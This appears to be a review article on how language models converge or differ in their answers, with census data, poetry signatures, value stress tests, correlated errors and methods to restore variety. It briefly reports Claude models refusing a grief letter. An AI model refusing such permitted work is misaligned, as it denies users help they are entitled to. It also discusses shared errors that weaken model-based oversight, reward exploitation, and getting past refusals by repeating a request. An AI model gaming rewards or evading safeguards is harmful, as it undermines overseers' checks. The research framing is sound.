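The census covers single words in English, so it can't detect differences in reasoning, tone or longer argument. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) instead asks models for ranked lists, because differences between models may be hardest to see in a single answer. Two models that both say "oak" might go on to list different trees. The shared second choices in the census make this less likely for categories such as condiments, but they come only from models that didn't give the most common answer.

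Even a small change in format affects the answers. For *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), Parikh asked for the same words in JSON, a data format that software uses to exchange information. The share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits to 1.58. Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean as its colour in ordinary chat but always did in JSON. Asking for square brackets around the answer made answers slightly more varied. Software that asks models to choose among good options may therefore get more uniform answers than people do in a chat window.

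Parikh reached all the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to the companies that run them. The company running a model can affect its answers. Bruckner found a median distance of 0.23 bits between copies of the same model run by different companies. The distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between different models. Bruckner also found that one company's flagship model, which is also in the census, was statistically indistinguishable from an open Qwen model. A panel may therefore contain fewer independent models than it lists.

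Parikh is the study's only author. Claude models helped run the study, build the analysis and edit the text, although they were also among its subjects. The prompts, answers and analysis code are public, so other researchers can check the counts. The study also compares answers by exact matching, which leaves less room for bias than having a model grade them.

### Whether newer releases agree more

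If learning from users makes models alike, later models should give more common answers than earlier ones. Parikh compared scores with release order for 58 models from six companies. In the table, a negative correlation means later models are more conventional. The last column compares only models in the same size tier, because companies sell both small, fast models and large flagships.

| Family | An early release (bits) | A recent release (bits) | Correlation within a size tier |
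|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2.06 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.24 | −0.47 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro, 2.11 | 3.8 Flash, 1.20 | −0.89 (Flash models) |
| Grok | 4.20, 1.82 | 4.7, 1.20 | −0.60 |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B, 1.98 | 3.8 2.4T, 1.20 | −0.70 (flagships) |
| Claude | 3 Haiku, 2.29 | Sonnet 5.5, 1.98 | +0.40 (flagships) |

Scores for DeepSeek's models, the sixth family, rose and fell without a clear trend. Claude's scores fell to 1.00 with Opus 4.5 and stayed low until the fifth generation, when they partly recovered. Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored between 1.67 and 1.98, but Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed between 1.19 and 1.35.

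Four of the six families became more conventional, but the industry as a whole did not clearly do so. Across all six, the correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27, which would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Within size tiers it shrank to −0.12, which is compatible with no trend. Excluding Claude made the correlation within tiers −0.40, but Parikh tried this after seeing the results, so it is weak evidence of a general trend.

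The large number of newer models in the pool doesn't seem to be the only reason they score as conventional. When Parikh scored models against pools with equal numbers from three periods, the ranking hardly changed (the correlation was 0.986).

Studies of longer answers have found different trends. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* measures the embedding distance between answers from different companies' models, using 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. For lists of unusual uses for objects, the distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For ordinary open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Embeddings also reflect length and layout, so some of this fall could come from models formatting their lists more alike.

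By contrast, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) finds that from 2024 to 2026, each model became more repetitive while different models grew further apart, on three measures it presents as representative. It also finds that different models' answers share much of their content but differ in features such as how they open and close, so models could converge in one respect and diverge in another.

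The census is the closest available test of growing convergence, because successive models from several companies answered the same questions and it measures how often their answers match. But it can't isolate the effect of learning from users. A new release can also be trained on newer web text and different example answers, and can reason more, and companies don't disclose how much they trained on users' reactions. In Parikh's test of training stages, supervised fine-tuning moved models the most towards common answers, so newer example answers could have lowered the scores without any feedback from users. It is equally hard to tell what caused the recovery in some Claude models.

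Parikh also checked whether models change during use. In September and October, 41 models answered prompts they had already answered in July. The divergence between the two sets of answers was 0.031 bits per category, hardly more than the 0.028 between random halves of the same answers. This stability would be expected if companies didn't change the weights, since each prompt started a new conversation without stored memories. If the companies learned from users during those months, the effects would appear in later releases or in individual users' assistants, which this check didn't cover.

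## Where models differ in style and values, and where they share mistakes

A one-word answer is too short to show a model's style, but in longer answers, models from different companies can make the same points with different wording, layout and tone. They can also weigh competing values differently when a request forces a choice between them. But on questions with a right answer, they often make the same mistakes.

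### Similar content in different forms

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* compares answers on 25 measures, grouped under meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. Eighteen models each gave at least 30 usable answers to 279 open-ended requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection. The researchers first removed instructions such as "write in bullet points" from the requests because they would have made the answers' formatting alike.

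For each measure, they calculated the average distance between two answers to the same request from one model (D_intra) and from two different models (D_inter). They also calculated the distance between answers drawn at random from all models and requests (D_random). They then combined the three:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

N is 1 when different models' answers are as close as one model's repeated answers, and 0 when they are as far apart as random pairs.

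| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the whole answer (embedding) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Meaning, matched sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared phrases (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Whether the answer has headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
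| Stock closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

The researchers conclude that models say similar things in different words, but N exaggerates the contrast. N is high for meaning because random pairs usually answer different requests, the same flaw that Schaeffer and colleagues found in the Artificial Hivemind study's null. Stock openings probably depend much less on the request. If they didn't depend on it at all, random pairs would be about as similar as pairs from two different models, and N would be near 0 even if the models hardly differed. The researchers acknowledge that random pairs are a poor reference for such measures and use N only as a rough ranking.

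The raw distances are easier to interpret. In 8% of pairs of answers from the same model, one answer used headers and the other didn't, compared with 40% of pairs from different models. The distance in wording increased much less, from 0.837 within a model to 0.939 between models, because even one model's repeated answers share few phrases.

When eight people rated 90 pairs of answers, their judgements of overall similarity depended mostly on meaning, but also on form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with their ratings of meaning, compared with 0.61 for the sentence-by-sentence measure. Embedding similarity correlated at only 0.14 with their ratings of form, though the researchers had edited some answers to change the form and keep the meaning, which would lower that figure.

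Whether models seem to grow more alike or more different can depend on the measure. Among 15 open models from five families, the embedding distance between families fell by 10% from 2024 to 2026, while the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%. Models became more alike in whether they used lists, but the difference in their stock closings more than doubled. The distance between models rose significantly on 14 measures and fell on 7. The models' sizes and designs also changed between years, so these trends don't have a single clear cause.

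The study also followed two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through post-training. The embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RL. Meanwhile, they grew further apart in their use of headers and stock openings and closings. Preference training can therefore bring two models' content closer, consistent with the argument for convergence, while their presentation diverges. But this is one pair of models, and the Allen Institute for AI built both, so they may have converged because their preference data was similar.

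### Stock words and signatures in poetry

Poems show a similar mix of shared and distinctive habits. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) paired 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had 19 models each write a request for every pair, so that no single wording would shape the results. Sixteen open models then answered all 70,680 requests, producing about 1.13 million English poems.

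Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and one of Mistral's Ministral models used it in 65%. Other common words were specific to particular model families. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems, and Qwen3 models used "world" in up to 63% of theirs.

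Families also had favourite openings. The Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Gemma often started with dust motes, which no other family did, but every other family's favourite opening also appeared in at least one other family. Given the same request for a haiku about incarceration, OLMo 3.1 32B began with "Cold stone walls confine" and Llama 3.2 3B with "Cold steel walls confine".

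Matthews and Hamilton also compared pairs of poems by the share of their distinct content words that appeared in both. For poems of the same form and subject, this share was higher on average when one model had written both than when the models were chosen at random. They argue this complicates the claim that model families are converging on the same kind of mode collapse.

They also list words that only one family used, but these are weaker evidence of a signature than "plea". Some are errors, such as "eting", which GPT-OSS produced by splitting "fleeting" with a dash. Others are ordinary words that happened to appear in only one family's poems, such as "initially" in Gemma's.

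The models could use far more words than they usually did. Each one rhymed at least 3,794 different words, but the most common 1% of its rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of its rhymes. The most common 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of content-word appearances, counting each word once per poem, compared with 25% in a collection of 1,442 poems by people.

The gap between models and people is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because each model wrote about 70,000 poems. A larger collection usually contains more different words, so its top 1% includes more words. If the human poems contained 10,000 different words and a model's poems 40,000, the top 1% would be the 100 most common words in the human poems and the 400 most common in the model's.

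### Recognising a model by its writing

These habits are consistent enough that a program can usually tell which of several models wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

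This accuracy sets a minimum for the divergence D between the models, since D is the average number of bits an answer reveals about its source. If a classifier for five equally common models has an error rate of e, a result known as Fano's inequality gives

D ≥ log₂ 5 − h(e) − e log₂ 4

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The table applies this to the accuracies that Sun and colleagues obtained after they altered the texts in various ways and retrained the classifier.

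| What the classifier saw | Accuracy | Minimum divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The original answer | 97.1% | 2.07 |
| The answer translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 1.75 |
| A paraphrase | 91.4% | 1.73 |
| The words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% | 1.60 |
| Only the formatting, such as headers and bold text | 73.1% | 0.94 |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 0.50 |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% | 0.14 |

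The maximum for five models is 2.32 bits, so when each whole text counts as a separate answer, the original answers differ almost as much as possible. In the One-Word Census, by contrast, models have little room to differ when they name a tree. Both results can hold because two models can write distinguishable paragraphs that both recommend an oak.

If a classifier can tell models apart with high accuracy, they differ consistently, but the differences may be unimportant. Suppose two models always compare time to a river, and one always begins with "Certainly" while the other never does. The classifier could tell them apart every time, although a user would get the same metaphor from both.

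Length and layout explain little of the classifier's accuracy. In a test with four smaller open models, it was 96.3% for ordinary answers, 93.0% when the models had to stay under 100 words, and 91.4% when they had to write plain text. Word choice explains much more, since shuffling the words lowered accuracy only slightly. Sun and colleagues take the results for translated and summarized answers as evidence that models also differ in what they say. But a translation keeps the amount of detail and the order of the points, so some of the remaining difference may be in presentation.

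Fine-tuning data can create or remove these signatures. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy in distinguishing the two models fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. They also fine-tuned one Qwen base model separately on answers from Llama and from Gemma, and a classifier distinguished the two versions with 98.9% accuracy. The fine-tuning answers thus affected style much more than the base model did, which supports the idea that distillation makes models alike.

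### How models weigh competing values

Companies write specifications to shape their models' values as well as their style. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that bring out differences in values. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs, so doing what the user asks conflicts with giving the company sound advice.

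The researchers generated more than 410,000 scenarios and selected a varied set of 300,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded, and each response was scored on both values from 0 (strongly opposes) to 6 (strongly favours). At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios (about 73%), and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 (about 23%).

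The 73% figure makes disagreement seem more common than it is, because twelve models form 66 pairs and one unusual answer is enough for a scenario to count. The researchers also designed many of the requests to be difficult, so models probably disagree less often in everyday use. Each model had only one score per scenario and value, so it is impossible to tell how much that score would have changed on a second try.

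When models disagreed, those from the same company often expressed similar priorities. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. OpenAI's models favoured efficiency and technical excellence, while Gemini and Grok showed more emotional depth and critical thinking. Companies didn't differ clearly on other values, such as business effectiveness, although some individual models expressed that value 4.5 times as often as others. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, and its model Claude 4 Opus wrote the scoring scales and named the values in each response, so how it interprets values could have affected the pattern.

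Some disagreements were easy to see. Three Claude models declined to write a letter in the voice of a user's late father because it might blur boundaries during grief. When a user demanded to know whom to vote for, GPT-4.1 named Joe Biden and Grok 4 named Kamala Harris. Both are Democrats, so whether those answers count as different depends on whether one compares candidates or parties.

A company's specification doesn't fully determine its models' choices. The study also found more than 26,000 scenarios in which OpenAI's five models disagreed strongly, even though OpenAI had trained them all to follow the same specification. Three judge models from different companies checked responses against that specification, and any two of them agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. So two companies that adopted the same specification but used different judges in training might still reward different answers.

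### Evidence that values converge

Other studies find that models' broad priorities are similar. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses each model's choices between outcomes to assign those outcomes numerical values, or utilities. More capable models had more similar utilities, a trend the study calls utility convergence.

*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) had eight models make 366,120 forced choices and ranked ten basic values by how often each one won. All eight put universalism (concern for all people and nature) and security in their top three; four placed universalism first and the other four security. Hedonism or power came last for every model.

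These findings are compatible with the stress test because models can rank values in the same order but differ in how much more one value matters than another, and close trade-offs depend on that difference. Universalism was in the top three for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, but it won 92% of its comparisons for Claude and 74% for Grok. The stress test also concentrates on cases where models disagree, while a ranking averages over easy and hard choices.

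*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing a model's deployment context changed how it ranked countries. Two companies' models could therefore have similar values when tested outside any product but different values inside the companies' products, or the reverse.

Similar rankings among models also need to be compared with people's rankings, since most people may put security above power too. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compares the priorities of leading models in medical decisions with those of a panel of physicians. The models differed substantially from one another, and most fell within the range of differences among the physicians. But according to the paper, a patient deals only with the model in use at the clinic, so variety among models doesn't give that patient a second opinion.

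*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that people and models wrote for stories in several languages. The models' morals were more alike across languages than people's, and relied more on widely shared values such as security and benevolence. Readers choosing between morals written by people favoured those from their own culture, but they preferred the models' morals to human ones in every condition tested. If a company rewarded its model for writing the morals readers preferred, readers from different cultures would all push it towards the same widely acceptable lessons, much as the Borda rule favours an answer that few people dislike.

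### When models are wrong together

On questions with a right answer, agreement is good as long as the answer is correct. Shared mistakes are a problem because people often use one model to check another. If two models each have an error rate of e and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong on a question is

e² + ρ e(1 − e)

If two models each get 10% of questions wrong, both are wrong on 1% of questions when their errors are independent, and on 5.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. With that correlation, the second model is wrong on 55% of the questions the first one gets wrong, instead of 10%.

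Adding more models may not help much if they share mistakes. Suppose five models each have a 10% chance of being wrong on any question. On half of the questions they are either all right or all wrong, and on the other half they err independently. Any two models' errors then have a correlation of 0.5, and all five models are wrong on 5% of questions. If all their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on one question in 100,000.

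*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

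Random guessing is an easy baseline to exceed, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70% of mistakes on a question go to one wrong option, 20% to another and 10% to the third, two models that err independently will still choose the same option 54% of the time when both are wrong. People would choose many of the same wrong answers too, but the study doesn't include human answers. Whatever its cause, a shared mistake is still harmful when someone relies on one model to check another.

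More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models came from the same company. On the first leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation rise in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5 percentage points more agreement, and having the same developer with about 2 points more.

Errors in the answer key could explain part of this link. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of questions and good models all give the true answer to those. These questions would make up 5% of the apparent mistakes of a model scored at 60% correct, but 20% for a model scored at 90%. Two accurate models would therefore seem to share more mistakes even if they shared no more real ones.

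Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the chance that two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities they give to each one. The expected agreement, c_exp, assumes that the models are independent, have the accuracy they actually have, and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For two models with 90% accuracy on four-option questions,

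c_exp = 0.9 × 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.813

If they actually agree 90% of the time, κ is about 0.46. It would be 0 if they agreed only as often as independent models would, and 1 if they always agreed.

The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups, and this trend was stronger for instruction-tuned models. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The result agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding, but CAPA has some of the same weaknesses because it treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen and relies on the answer key.

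The link to capability suggests that better training may make models fail in the same places, even without users' involvement. Newer models don't agree on everything, though. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from OpenAI and Google rate the same texts. The two companies' counts of specific details correlated at 0.75 for 2026 models, up from 0.43 for older ones, but their models still disagreed on most of the qualities measured.

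Shared mistakes also affect how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. A Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher grades to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A company that uses another company's model to score answers in training may therefore teach its own model some of the judge's mistakes.

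### Algorithmic monoculture

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed how this affects hiring in 2021. As Kim and colleagues describe this research, employers who share an algorithm can end up with worse staff because they all overlook the same strong applicants when it underrates them. If employers used different algorithms, one of them might notice those applicants. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied the harm to applicants, asking whether systems built from the same components reject the same people, who may then be shut out of every job.

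Kim and colleagues tested these ideas in simulations with real CVs and job descriptions scored by 20 language models. In one simulation, every employer advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all employers used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interviews, however many employers there were. If 20 employers each chose independently at random, only 0.3% would get none. When 20 employers used a mixture of models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but the gap between 0.3% and 20% shows that using different models doesn't make decisions independent.

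Another simulation gave each employer one position and let applicants choose between offers. Employers did worst when they all used the same model and best when they used recent models from five companies. These recent models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

When all employers used one model, successful applicants were more likely to get a job they wanted, because the same few applicants received many offers and could choose among them. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of sending out many applications. Applying for 30 jobs instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired when employers chose at random, but only twice as likely when they shared a model.

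## Whether developers can keep variety

Mode collapse may be unavoidable if a model is to be useful, or it may result from choices that developers could change. Attempts to restore variety help show which is true. If rewording a request brings out many more good answers, training has made those answers rare without removing them. If two models built on the same base differ greatly in variety, the loss depends on how developers train them.

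Jiang and colleagues concluded that making answers more varied requires changes to training. They had tested one method that is applied when the model is used, min-p sampling, which its inventors claimed increases variety. Most answers stayed similar. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one method's failure is weak evidence about others, and that Jiang and colleagues did not test any changes to training either. They also doubt that min-p increases variety. In an earlier reanalysis, Schaeffer and two co-workers found that the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors showed no advantage for min-p over ordinary sampling.

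### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared the prompt "Write a metaphor about" a topic with five rewordings they had chosen in advance. One only added the word "creative", and another asked for an original, memorable metaphor without clichés. The others suggested an unexpected domain, told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, or asked it to work out what most language models would write and then do something different. The same 15 models answered each version 50 times for each of the 12 topics.

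All five rewordings raised the average variety within models and in the pooled answers. The pool's average dissimilarity rose least, by 9.7%, with the instruction to avoid what other models would write, and most, by 29.8%, with the poet prompt.

| Measure | Plain request | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average dissimilarity of two answers from the pool | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Effective number of directions in which one model's answers vary | 17.4 | 28.9 |
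| The same for all models' answers together | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Share of the most common idea, among answers with a recognised idea | 48% | 34% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

The measures in the first three rows, which are based on embeddings, rose much more clearly than the number of ideas, whose increase could easily be due to chance. But the method for counting ideas was likely to miss new ones, because a language model sorted 100 answers per topic and kept only the ideas that appeared at least ten times. The share of answers without a recognised idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45% under the two rewordings checked this way. Those answers could contain many rare ideas or just odd one-off phrasing.

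Length doesn't explain the gains, since the poet prompt produced the shortest answers. The experiment shows that one sentence of instruction can move models away from their usual answers. Nobody rated the metaphors, so we don't know whether readers would like the new ones. A company could add such a sentence to prompts automatically, so users wouldn't have to know to write it themselves.

### Asking for several answers at once

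Verbalized Sampling is a more systematic prompt from Zhang and colleagues, who also proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse. An example is "Write five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each." A program can then pick one joke at random according to those probabilities, or the user can read all five.

The method assumes that a collapsed model gives its most likely reply to any request. If a user asks for one coffee joke, that reply is a particular joke about coffee that got mugged. If the user asks for five, the most likely reply is a list, which has to contain different jokes. Asking for the probability of each answer is meant to recover how common it was in the base model. Users can also control how unusual the answers are, for example by requesting only those with a probability below 1%.

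Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers to each of 100 requests for poems, stories and jokes. They measured variety with embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 100, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score quality. The table shows averages across the models they tested.

| | One answer | List of five | Five with probabilities | Reasoning, then five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems: variety | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
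| Poems: quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 | 64.7 |
| Stories: variety | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
| Stories: quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Jokes: variety | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 |
| Jokes: quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 83.0 |

Verbalized Sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as single requests did, with little loss of quality on average, though the effect on quality differed between models. For poems, the quality score fell by about five points for GPT-4.1 and rose by nine for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also did the scoring.

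Asking for a list accounts for most of this gain (59% for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes), and the probabilities add the rest. The probabilities mattered more when people rated pairs of answers from one model per task, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Stories scored 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. For jokes, the list alone again accounted for nearly all of the gain.

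*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found Verbalized Sampling no better than asking a model for all the answers it can think of. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. But with a plain request in the system prompt, the standing instructions above a conversation, it covered only 76.3%, so the instruction's position may matter more than whether it asks for probabilities.

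In the test by Zhang and colleagues, stories and jokes from separate lists must have differed from one another more than those requested one at a time. Items on the same list have to differ, but each answer shared a list with only 4 of the other 29. Even if answers on the same list had nothing in common, that could not produce the whole gain in variety. These models had therefore kept many alternatives that they rarely gave when asked for one.

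This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that developers cannot deal with the loss of variety solely at the time of use. In their narrow test at that stage, they switched off the model's written reasoning, which restored almost no variety and made answers less accurate. This result rules out the reasoning format as the cause, but provides little evidence about prompts that ask for alternatives.

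### The same new favourites

A prompt that makes one model's answers more varied can still leave different models giving similar answers. Parikh asked 44 models to "Name an unusual fruit" and got 12 different fruits, three times as many as when the prompt simply asked for a fruit. But 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan, and the top three fruits made up 84%. Even if the other nine were equally common, the answers were at most as varied as an even choice among about 4.7 fruits.

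Asking a model for an unusual example seems to replace one typical answer with another. Models from different companies associate "fruit" with apple and "unusual fruit" with durian, so a thousand people who each ask an assistant to surprise them could get much the same answer.

The metaphor experiment had a similar result. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated each model's average position in the embedding space and compared these averages. Four of the five reworded prompts moved the averages 3% to 12% closer together, and the fifth, about an unexpected domain, moved them 4% further apart. The averages also spread in 7% to 26% more directions, so the models didn't all move in exactly the same way. But most of the added variety was within each model's responses.

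Telling models to avoid the usual answer can fail to add variety when they share their second choices, as they do for condiments and inventors in the One-Word Census. If every model avoids the river, they may all choose the same next image. This could explain why telling models to avoid what others would write raised the pool's variety least, although nobody has tested this.

### Rewarding variety in training

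Developers can also change the reward used in training. For example, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing an answer's reward by the probability that the model gives that answer. Suppose a model compares time to a river in eight answers out of ten and to a thief in the other two, and a judge scores the river at 1 and the thief at 0.9. Ordinary training favours the river because it scores higher. After the division, the river's reward is 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the thief's is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so training makes the thief more common.

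The pressure stops when both images have the same score after division, which happens when their probabilities are proportional to their original scores. The model then writes about the river 53% of the time and the thief 47%. Its average original score is 0.95, compared with 1 if it always wrote about the river, so the variety lowers quality by 5%.

Poor answers are a bigger danger. If the model could also write 100 kinds of nonsense, each with a score of 0.01, together they would make up about a third of its output. The method therefore needs a judge that scores bad answers at almost zero.

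GX-Chen and colleagues avoid this by adjusting rewards only for answers above a quality threshold. The formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty of strength β shows how large the adjustment has to be. If b is the good answer that the starting model likes best, an equally good answer a becomes just as likely when its reward rises by

β ln[p₀(b) / p₀(a)]

In the earlier example where only A and C are good, ordinary training at β = 0.2 left laboratory 1's model giving A 71% of the time and C 28%. If C's reward rises by 0.18, the model gives A and C just under 50% of the time each and almost never gives B. The threshold is now the weak point, because a bad answer that scores above it becomes as common as the good ones.

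Some newer methods let developers control how much a model's answers vary. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a form of reinforcement learning designed for both quality and variety. It adds mode tokens to the input, and the kind of answer depends on which token is used. The idea was inspired by training several agents together. With mode tokens, the randomness can come from outside the model. If each of eight tokens led to a different fixed answer, a program that picked tokens at random would get 3 bits of variety, even though the model always gave the same answer to the same input. A developer who needed consistency could use the same token every time.

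*PRISM* (2026) uses a similar control to help reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. In this kind of training, a model learns by comparing several attempts at a problem, and if they all follow the same approach, it never discovers a better one. *PRISM* reports that its method keeps attempts varied during training, whereas starting from supervised fine-tuning, as is standard, led to collapse. Companies therefore have a reason to keep variety even if users don't ask for it.

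Varied training examples can also help. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 mathematics questions using several prompting methods, then fine-tuned small models on worked solutions to them. One Qwen model solved 40.7% of test problems before this training. Training on questions requested one at a time lowered its score to 34.5%, while training on questions requested in lists raised it to 42.1% and training on questions from Verbalized Sampling raised it to 45.5%.

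Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want variety against taking example answers from only one or two other models. Broader examples delayed the loss of variety in their OLMo models but didn't prevent it. They suspect that only a change to the training method would raise the final level of variety.

Their results for stories suggest that a developer who keeps variety might have to give up some quality. More than 97% of the time, a judge model preferred the fully trained assistants' less varied stories to the base model's. The models trained by reinforcement learning alone kept nearly all the variety, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time. The results show that merely training a model less is a poor way to keep variety, but not that good stories have to be alike, because none of these models was rewarded for varied stories.

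### Two models from one base

The best sign that collapse depends on developers' choices comes from DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2. The two share a base model, although v3.2 had further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe. In Parikh's census, v3-0324 averages 1.61 bits of surprisal and v3.2 averages 3.23, the third-highest score of 105 models. The difference of 1.62 bits means v3.2's answers are on average about a third as common among other models as v3-0324's.

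The extra variety doesn't seem to be just mistakes. Other models gave 92% of v3.2's answers at least once, and Parikh's examples, such as Esperanto for a language and the Charleston for a dance, are valid answers.

Much of the difference comes from how widely v3.2 spreads its answers. When Parikh removed random sampling by setting the temperature to 0, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03, and the gap shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55. About two-thirds of the original gap therefore came from sampling, and the rest from differences in the most likely answers.

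This compares two finished products, so it can't show which part of the training made the difference, or whether DeepSeek intended it. The variety didn't last, since the two v4 models score 1.81 and 1.89. Parikh concludes that the degree of collapse isn't inevitable, and that companies apparently don't track it when they release a model.

### Within one model or between models

Most of these interventions act on a single model, and their effect on the likeness between companies' models can be quite different.

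| Intervention | Variety within a model | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the request | Rises | Changes little; models may share new favourites |
| Asking for several answers | Rises | Not tested |
| Example answers from more sources | Falls later in training | Could shrink if companies use the same sources |
| Equal reward for all good answers | Rises | Shrinks if companies accept the same answers |
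| Sending requests to different models | Stays the same | Stays the same, but users see more of it |
| Learning from each user separately | Can fall | Can grow between users' instances |

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* uses the approach in the fifth row. It trains a router, a program that chooses which model should answer a request, because no single model gives the most varied answers to every request. A router can only use differences that already exist between models, so it would add little variety to a request to name a tree, since nearly every model answers "oak".

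For someone who wants a fresh metaphor, variety within a model may be enough. If every company's model chose evenly among the same hundred good metaphors, the models would be identical by every measure of divergence, but two users would rarely get the same one. Differences between models matter more when people use one model to check another, because models with the same answer probabilities tend to fail on the same questions. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't solve this. When Karouzos and colleagues took each model's most common answer out of 16 on questions built around popular misconceptions, every model did worse than it did with a single answer.

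### When less variety is better

Variety is worth keeping only when a question has several good answers. The OLMo base model gave more varied answers than the trained models partly because more of its answers were wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much variety produces random, unhelpful replies and too little produces repetitive ones that exploit the reward. It recommends tracking the entropy of answers, the share of distinct phrases and the spread of rewards during training, and treating a fall in all three at once as a sign of collapse.

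Consistency is also valuable. Two customers who make the same refund request to a company's assistant should get the same decision, and a programmer who builds software on a model needs it to keep behaving as it did in testing.

The argument is stronger for safety, because a person can repeat a dangerous request. If a model refuses 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. With a refusal rate of 99.99%, the chance is about 1%. Raising the variety of all answers equally would make such failures more likely. Zhang and colleagues report that Verbalized Sampling didn't reduce safety or factual accuracy, but a developer would need to check this for its own model and prompts.

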